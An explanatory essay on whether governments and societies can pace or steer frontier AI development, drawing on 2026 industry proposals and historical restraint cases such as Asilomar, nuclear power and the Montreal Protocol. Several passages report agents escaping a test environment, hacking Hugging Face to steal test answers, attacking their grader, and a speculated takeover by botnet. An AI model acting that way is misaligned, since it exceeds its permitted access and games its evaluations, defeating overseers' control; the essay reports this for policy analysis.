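# Can governments and societies control the speed and direction of frontier AI development?

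## What does it mean to control the pace of AI development?

Controlling the pace of AI development means deliberately deciding how fast frontier models improve, and in which direction, instead of leaving both to competition and what the technology allows. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. A handful of companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States, with several Chinese companies some months behind. For years, most of the people who wanted to slow these companies down did not work for them, but in 2026 the companies' chief scientists and a few of their chief executives began asking for the means to do so.

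### From chips to public release

To start building a frontier model, a developer buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips and gathers an enormous body of text, code and images. Compute, the processing power that the chips supply, is the most physical ingredient. Someone has to manufacture, house and power the chips, so a government can obstruct development by restricting sales or construction. Scarcity might have the same effect without anyone deciding on it. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, lists chip fabrication and the growth of the electricity grid among the things that could hold progress back.

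Pretraining comes next. The model predicts each next fragment of text in the data, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (its "weights", many billions of numbers) a little after every error. A run takes weeks or months, and a company can move its start date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to guard the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between two runs.

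Even a sincere delay at this point may change little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model built at the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. In the median case, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later, because the rest of Anthropic's research continued during the delay. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

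A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. In reinforcement learning, a large part of this stage, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software makes the successful kinds of behaviour more likely. Developers also train in refusals and other safeguards after pretraining. Gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment. A rule that covers only pretraining therefore misses a growing share of these gains.

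Then the company's own staff start using the model, often before anyone else has access. The public sees almost nothing of this stage, called internal deployment, but a company can still withdraw a model during it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. One was an internal research prototype. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted its researchers' access to it.

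The most familiar controls apply to public release. Nolan writes that OpenAI, under pressure from US officials, delayed the full release of its model GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, and that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. A developer can also release a model while limiting one use of it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, cites a passage in Anthropic's documentation stating that the company deliberately made the same two models less effective at helping people build frontier models.

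Control over a model after its release depends on the type of model. A developer that runs a model on chips it controls can withdraw it, because the model has to run on those chips to produce each answer, a process called inference. An open-weight model cannot be recalled, because anyone can download its parameters. Rivals can copy part of even a closed model's ability by training their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

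### When models help to build models

Internal deployment is important to the pace of AI development because companies can use a model to help build the next one. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes it as a spectrum rather than something a company either does or does not do. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code for filtering data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, and that model the next one, without humans intervening or understanding the process. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

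Anthropic moved in stages from code written by people to code written mostly by AI. Until 2023 its staff wrote their code themselves. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, then they let agents edit whole files, and by mid-2026 the agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Code is easier to count than other work, though, and Anthropic concedes that the increase in code overstates the real gain in productivity.

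In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, with a measurable gap between the worst and best possible results. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents' work went well beyond routine coding, but it did not amount to a model deciding for itself what to build.

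What there is to control depends on where a company is on this spectrum. As long as people choose the problems and check the work, the hours they can work limit the speed of development. Anthropic has already found that human code review is becoming a bottleneck. At the far end of the spectrum, where people no longer do either, that limit disappears. Favaro and Clark expect that progress would then depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly AI systems found ways to use it better.

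The term causes some confusion. Favaro and Clark, who reserve it for the far end of the range, wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic was not there yet. Amodei wrote in September that it was starting to happen across the industry, but he applies the term to the whole range, so the two claims can both be right.

### Stopping, pacing, steering and safety rules

People who talk about "slowing AI down" often mean different things. Some want a pause, which would halt the development of frontier capabilities for a period or until a condition is met. Lifland, for example, wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the competition permits.

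Pacing AI development means setting its speed, which need not mean stopping it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under this proposal, companies would take the time they need to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Steering concerns what developers build more than how quickly they build it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants developers to stay away from superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of that campaign, presents the alternative as controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education, and contrasts this approach with "slowing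 down AI development".

Lastly, some safety rules do not limit the speed of development. A developer can test its models, report incidents and layer several safeguards so that no single failure is fatal. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering defence-in-depth. None of these measures has to delay a model if the safety work runs alongside the rest of development.

In practice these categories overlap. A testing requirement is a safety rule, but it becomes a halt for any model that fails. The superintelligence campaign demands a stop to one line of development and a change of direction for the field. Amodei's latest proposals combine risk assessments and audits, which need not slow anyone, with speed limits, which would. The distinction still matters for weighing evidence, because a government that gets companies to publish safety reports has shown that it can regulate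 AI, but not that it can slow AI down.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 proposals

The first demand to gain wide attention was for a pause. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, quoted in GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the companies did not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarifies that the institute did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market, and suggests the compute used in a training run as a rough measure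 of a model's power. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. The unusual mix of signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The number of signatories later passed 71,000. Critics such as the policy writer Dean Ball pointed out that nobody had explained how a moratorium would work. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, defenders replied that agreement on the aim is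 what moves people to work out the details.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to slow or pause its own development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Within days OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

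On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warn that automated AI research could advance AI capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They want the US government to back work with other countries on the technical methods and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

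The text had 1,134 signatures at launch, about a quarter of them anonymous by the count of akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list that day, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the text as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. Of the other two big employers, Meta declined to comment when CNN asked for a response and Google did not immediately reply, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On the day the text came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,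 complained that his rivals' talk was full of doom.

The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but left open whether anyone should use it. They did not ask any company to pause or slow down at that time. They also named no speed, no compute threshold, no event that would trigger a slowdown, and no body that would decide on one.

That vagueness let people with quite different views sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. His colleague Joshua Achiam said he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not expand too far, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

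In September, Amodei went further and argued that the companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. His plan had three steps: evaluators embedded in each company with roughly the access of an employee, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. On 30 November he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation. Besides the delayed pretraining run, he announced a trial 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He still rejects a pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable".

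Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said in July, "It is their company. They could just stop." He is right about a single company. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Altman's remarks in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Favaro and Clark argue that one company stopping mainly changes who is in front. The harder question is whether anyone can control the pace of the frontier as a whole, including rivals and foreign developers.

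Even the signatories had not settled whether anyone should control the pace of AI development, if it can be controlled. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed anyway because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

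## Have societies ever chosen how fast a technology develops?

Many people who doubt that anyone can control how fast AI develops have the same doubt about technology in general. Technological determinism, in its strong form, is the view that technology follows its own course, with each invention leading to the next, and that society adapts to the results. In the 1980s, sociologists such as Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman developed the opposing view, the social shaping of technology. They held that a technology can usually develop in several ways, and that money, law and habit determine which one it follows. For example, household refrigerators use electric motors instead of burning gas, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes this to the electric power industry's past influence over consumers.

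The belief that a technology's development is inevitable can affect policy whether or not it is true. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often treated AI as unstoppable. Senator Richard Blumenthal shared this assumption and used it to argue that attempts to pause AI were unfeasible.

### Is the course of technology fixed?

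In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the determinist case about as strongly as anyone has. They have a stake in it, since their company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy. Their main evidence is that inventors have repeatedly come up with the same things independently. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, an ocean apart, found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They argue that AI fits this pattern because the compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

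Inventions do not always follow so promptly. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time, and no one was trying to hold penicillin back. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago adds that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts.

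Drago also objects that the determinist claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology a society went without must not have mattered much. This is a fair objection to the broad claim. It is weaker against a narrower claim that Barnett and colleagues also defend, that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

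Even defenders of the narrower thesis concede that people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology. They deny only that people can forgo it entirely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which Sandberg quotes in *Differential Technology Development*, holds that unless development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. It doesn't specify when, and Sandberg points out that the order in which technologies arrive can still make a large difference to the danger. Someone could accept that advanced AI is coming and still think it worth having the safeguards first.

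### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem facing anyone who tries to steer a technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Later the harms are clear, but "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it in a line quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then companies have invested in the technology, customers have arranged their lives around it, and both have reasons to resist change.

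Governments have managed to control some technologies, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they could not. For example, they let millions of polluting cars onto the roads and later cut car emissions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that control has been easier in three situations: when a new technology does a familiar kind of harm, such as releasing a known pollutant, when engineers can build precautions into large systems such as reactors and airliners, and when the danger lies in the research itself. Control has been harder for capabilities that are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined", which describes general-purpose AI well.

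Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable rather than relying on better forecasting to solve the problem. This could mean keeping several technical options open and not depending on a few huge, expensive installations. Frontier AI is developing in the opposite way, with a handful of companies spending heavily on enormous data centres. But this concentration also makes it easier for governments to intervene. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, starts from a plan to gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres.

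### Five cases of restraint

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from one organism into another. They worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory. They had no power to enforce the request, but biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments and kept a few kinds of experiment off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and began relaxing them within about three years, as the fears faded.

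The restrictions delayed some experiments by only a year or two, and the company Genentech was making human insulin in bacteria by 1978. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept research prohibitions. Asilomar does show that this is possible, but the scientists involved gave up a short list of experiments for a short time, and few of them had a product at stake. In 1977, when several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, one in San Francisco broke the rules by using genetic material that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified.

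Human reproductive cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Most countries condemned or banned the cloning of people without a binding world treaty, and nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. Sandberg thinks the bans have held simply because hardly anyone wants the technology. Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as a counterexample to their thesis, but note that it would take decades to bring a country any competitive advantage. Countries give up little by banning cloning, so the bans are weak evidence about whether governments can control AI.

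Germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, has more obvious uses, such as preventing inherited disease. Embryo screening can already prevent many of the same diseases, so forgoing germline editing has probably done little harm so far. Many countries had laws against it, and a strong professional norm opposed it, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from edited embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. One determined researcher could break the norm with fairly ordinary equipment, but no rush of imitators followed. Grace finds it notable that countries have refrained from human genetic modification without any explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive.

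Nuclear power is a harder test because everybody wanted the electricity it produced. Local opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its remaining reactors within a few years. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government decided to shut its plants, and the last closed in 2023. AI Impacts' catalogue *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the countries concerned gave up between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives. The figure for lives is plausible because coal is so much more harmful than nuclear power. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, respiratory illness from coal-fired electricity killed about 13,200 Americans in 2010, more than three times the number expected ever to die from the Chernobyl disaster.

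It is less clear how much of the nuclear slowdown was deliberate. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. Safety rules added to the costs, so the political and economic causes are hard to separate. The slowdown also didn't happen everywhere. France built most of its reactors in the same decades, and China is still building them. Countries that turned away from nuclear power could generate electricity from coal, oil and gas instead, which is why Barnett and colleagues do not think the case proves much.

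Governments came closest to setting a worldwide pace for a technology with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

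Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. As the evidence grew stronger, they brought the deadlines forward and turned the planned cut in CFCs into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for the rest. A modest early commitment with a procedure for tightening it may be the best answer to Collingridge's dilemma. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich countries set up a fund that has since approved about $4 billion to help poorer ones switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

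Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol much easier to accept. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support controls once it expected to sell the replacements. Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Monitoring stations can detect the gas from the other side of the world, so the cheating had little chance of staying hidden for good.

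### Restraint that failed

Biological weapons work is hard to detect. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but had no inspectors, and almost at once expanded its secret programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Its scientists soon used genetic engineering, a method Western biologists had briefly set aside for safety reasons, to make germs resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

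*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that obeyed them while constraining bad actors. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits this claim poorly, because the rules did not constrain it. Still, the programme does not seem to have given the Soviet Union any strategic advantage, and the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, suffered no obvious harm from doing so.

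American controls on encryption failed for a different reason. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The policy collapsed because the software was easy to copy and trade over the internet was growing. Sandberg concludes from cases like these that bans tend to hold when a technology needs large, expensive and visible installations, when few people want it, or when decisions and enforcement happen in one place. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective.

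Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test, since nothing else could do what they did. Early efforts to prevent them went badly. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep results on nuclear fission out of the journals, but a French team published anyway. By 1940 American journals were withholding papers, which kept them from Germany but did not slow the American bomb. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons scholars have drawn from this history, includes the warning that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

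The later record of restraint is better than determinists admit. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Most of the 30 or more countries that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up. This may be the most encouraging example of restraint, but it was restraint only in how far the weapons spread, and the countries that already had them went on to build far more powerful ones.

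### The technologies nobody remembers

Any list of cases like this one has a selection problem. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons governments built and forget the ones they did not. Few people have heard of radiological "death dust", which three governments abandoned, or of Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People who do learn of such a project tend to assume it would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and warns that many need much more analysis.

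Some technologies on the list may have been abandoned for reasons other than deliberate restraint. Nobody had a pressing use for Teller's bomb, and nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas attributes the decline of early American electric cars to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the short range of the batteries seems at least as likely a reason. There is also no count of the attempts at restraint that failed, so even 160 successes would not show how often restraint works.

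AI Impacts tries to screen out weak demand by collecting cases in which people had large incentives to proceed but held back out of concern for others. Besides nuclear power, its researchers have investigated geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. They estimate that forgoing challenge trials for COVID-19 led to between 100,000 and a million additional deaths and cost at least a trillion dollars. But nearly all the benefit of the trials would have gone to the public and very little to whoever ran them, whereas an AI company keeps the revenue from selling access to its model.

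Grace argues that nobody builds a machine whose only effect is to hurt its owner, and that no treaty is needed to prevent it. If advanced AI would be a disaster for its makers, demand for it should likewise be weak among anyone who understands this. The argument depends on the makers knowing in advance. A company that thinks disaster is unlikely, or expects to stop just short of it, still has every reason to continue. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas adds that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing during development. AI developers, however, can sell each model while they build the next.

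### How frontier AI compares

The table sets the main cases beside frontier AI on five features that seem to have mattered. The entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Number of actors | Visibility | Agreement about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Small at the time | Little recognised | A small research community | Low | Partial |
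| Human cloning | Low | Negligible | Few | Low | Nearly universal |
| Nuclear power | High, with substitutes | Indirect | Dozens of governments and utilities | High | Disputed |
| CFCs | High, with substitutes | Low | A small number of large producers | High | Broad by the late 1980s |
| Biological weapons | None | Uncertain | Several governments | Low | Broad |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | A handful, with others months behind | High for data centres, low for research | Disputed |

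Commercial value is the strongest factor against restraint. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, whose chief executive argues most publicly for pacing, is preparing to sell shares to the public and talks of a $30 trillion market. Karpf still argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. Frontier AI combines large profits for its developers with a clear military use, which none of the successful cases of restraint did.

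AI looks easier to control in that only a few companies can build frontier models, fewer than made CFCs, although others catch up within months. Some parts of AI development are also easier to monitor than others. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that AI's dependence on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain gives governments real leverage, but that research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor. As algorithms improve, people can do more with any compute that governments fail to control, so limits on compute weaken over time in a way that a ban on reactors does not.

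Cloning is a weak analogy for AI, because so few people wanted it. Asilomar is a fair model for researchers putting off a defined kind of experiment until they have agreed on precautions, but a poor one for slowing a whole industry. Berg later warned that agreements of this kind come too late once company scientists dominate a field. Nuclear power shows that a democracy can hold back a valuable technology on its own territory for decades, though people died as a result. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as reactors, so the same could happen to AI. But campaigners mostly wanted to stop the reactors, and no one chose the speed that resulted.

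The Montreal Protocol is the most useful precedent for how to restrict a technology. It phased out ozone-depleting chemicals through gradual cuts, trade restrictions and payments to poorer countries. This would be harder to copy for AI, because companies have no obvious substitute to sell. Drago thinks people should build one, AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, much as governments subsidised renewable energy until it could compete with coal. That might change the direction of AI development, but companies could still use the assistants to speed up AI research.

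Past failures to control technology are also relevant to AI. An open-weight model can spread as easily as encryption software did in the 1990s. As with Biopreparat's laboratories, it is hard to tell from outside whether a team working on better algorithms is keeping its promises, so any agreement covering such research would need a way to verify compliance.

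## What would be gained by slowing down, and what would it cost?

Restraint protected the ozone layer at modest cost, but in the case of nuclear power it probably cost lives. Whether slowing frontier AI would be worth it is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can do it. The argument for slowing down has three premises:

1. AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety research, and faster than the institutions that have to govern them.
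2. Developers and governments can use extra time to make a catastrophe less likely.
3. That reduction in risk is worth more than the delay costs.

Most writers on this question have in mind a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI systems, and the systems then kill or permanently disempower humanity. Someone can agree that this might happen and that more time would help prevent it, but still oppose a slowdown because they think the downsides of waiting are too great.

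### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons when he called for slower progress in September 2026. The first was that AI was speeding up its own development. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face.

A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the software that graded it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned. He thinks that within six to twelve months, one might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He adds that other companies, including his own, have had similar but less severe incidents.

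The attack is good evidence that a leading company can unintentionally train agents that behave this way. It is much weaker evidence about how fast the danger is growing, and the forecast of six to twelve months is Amodei's own judgement.

Political institutions are also falling behind. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

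Amodei still thinks that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have done much with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to align dangerous models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

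This is a good reply to anyone who wanted a pause in 2023 purely for alignment research, but it is less convincing as a reply to those who wanted time to prepare institutions. Legislators did not need to see a dangerous model before drafting a testing law or training inspectors. Three more years of such preparation would be useful now, although the 2023 letter asked for only six months.

### Turning time into safety

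Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities that help people develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

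Safety research, risk evaluation and the ability to restrain AI development each make up for some weakness in the others. Nobody would need to slow development if safety research moved fast enough. When it falls behind, developers have to wait for it, and without good risk evaluation they won't know when to start waiting or when to stop. A government that could halt AI development but couldn't reliably measure danger would probably halt it at the wrong time.

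Carlsmith argues that safety work takes time, and that people will fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. AI models can do much of the research, and he thinks this will help a great deal because human alignment researchers are few and slow, but the models need time too. He says that opponents of restraint who concede that such a failure is realistic have no plan for it except to die. This exaggerates a little, since an opponent might think that restraint would fail anyway or would cause some other disaster. Still, it is a fair challenge to anyone who treats slowing down as unthinkable.

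Extra time does not automatically make AI safer. A halt to all work on advanced models would also stop many of the experiments that might make them safe. Some pessimists accept this and would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can work on the safety problem later. Carlsmith prefers rules that allow alignment research to continue and that apply again at every new level of capability. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause, during which researchers solve the safety problem, followed by a race.

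The largest factual disagreement is over how much safer each year of delay would make AI. Amodei hopes that one or two years would help a great deal. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it would take many years to make the risk very small, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Neither side has much evidence. Anthropic's team of Claude agents made fast progress on one alignment problem with a clear score, but nobody has a good way to score whether a superintelligence would be safe.

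The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that slowing down is enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 would not avert the danger and that the driver has to stop. Whether he is right depends on what researchers can learn as development continues. Slowing down gives them more time to find out where the danger lies, but it only delays disaster if they are learning nothing.

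### Changing the order of inventions

A slowdown could also apply to only some technologies. Nick Bostrom proposed holding back dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up technologies that protect against them. This policy, called differential technology development, changes the direction of progress as well as its speed, so that protective technologies arrive before the dangerous ones.

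Suppose, for illustration, that AI models will be able to design a dangerous virus in two years, and that a system for detecting and treating new viruses will be ready in three. The world would be exposed for one year. If everything slowed to half speed, the virus would be possible after four years and the defence ready after six, so the exposure would last two years. Delaying only the dangerous capability by a year would remove the exposure, and so would finishing the defence a year early. A uniform slowdown could still give legislators time to catch up, but it would not make the defence ready before the virus is possible.

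The same technology is often both protective and dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to people who want to fix them and to people who want to exploit them. Techniques that make models follow instructions more reliably also make them more useful, which brings in money to develop the next model. Even a list of the most dangerous technologies can lead someone to pursue them. Because people disagree about what is dangerous, one optimistic developer can build something that everyone else has decided not to build.

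Amodei argues that AI will be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. If so, a slowdown should limit the use of models to improve AI, but not their use for security and alignment. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would go further and have developers build AI tools instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith likes the idea of steering AI development but suspects that people would have to give up more of AI's benefits than its advocates hope.

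### What waiting would cost

About 62 million people die each year, most of them from ageing and disease. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a well-aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases and perhaps reverse ageing. If so, each year of delay would lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the disease eventually will. He rejects the common comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette.

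Supporters of a slowdown take this seriously too. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A slowdown could also prolong poverty, if more advanced AI would have brought faster economic growth. One reader of Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, who agreed with most of its arguments, wrote that technological progress has been the main force behind humanity's success, and that this sets a very high bar for stopping almost any technology.

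During a slowdown at the frontier, doctors and biologists could still use existing models, and companies could still build products with them. Waiting would deprive society only of the benefits that require more capable models, and nobody knows how large those are. If weaker models turned out to be enough to cure many diseases, society would lose less by waiting for superintelligence.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause might never end. The public might come to see superintelligence as shameful or unthinkable, or officials might keep postponing the launch. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, they would always have personal reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks that competition would probably prevent a permanent pause as long as several countries or companies could go ahead. A slowdown controlled by a single country or international body would be the most effective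 kind, but also the most likely to become permanent.

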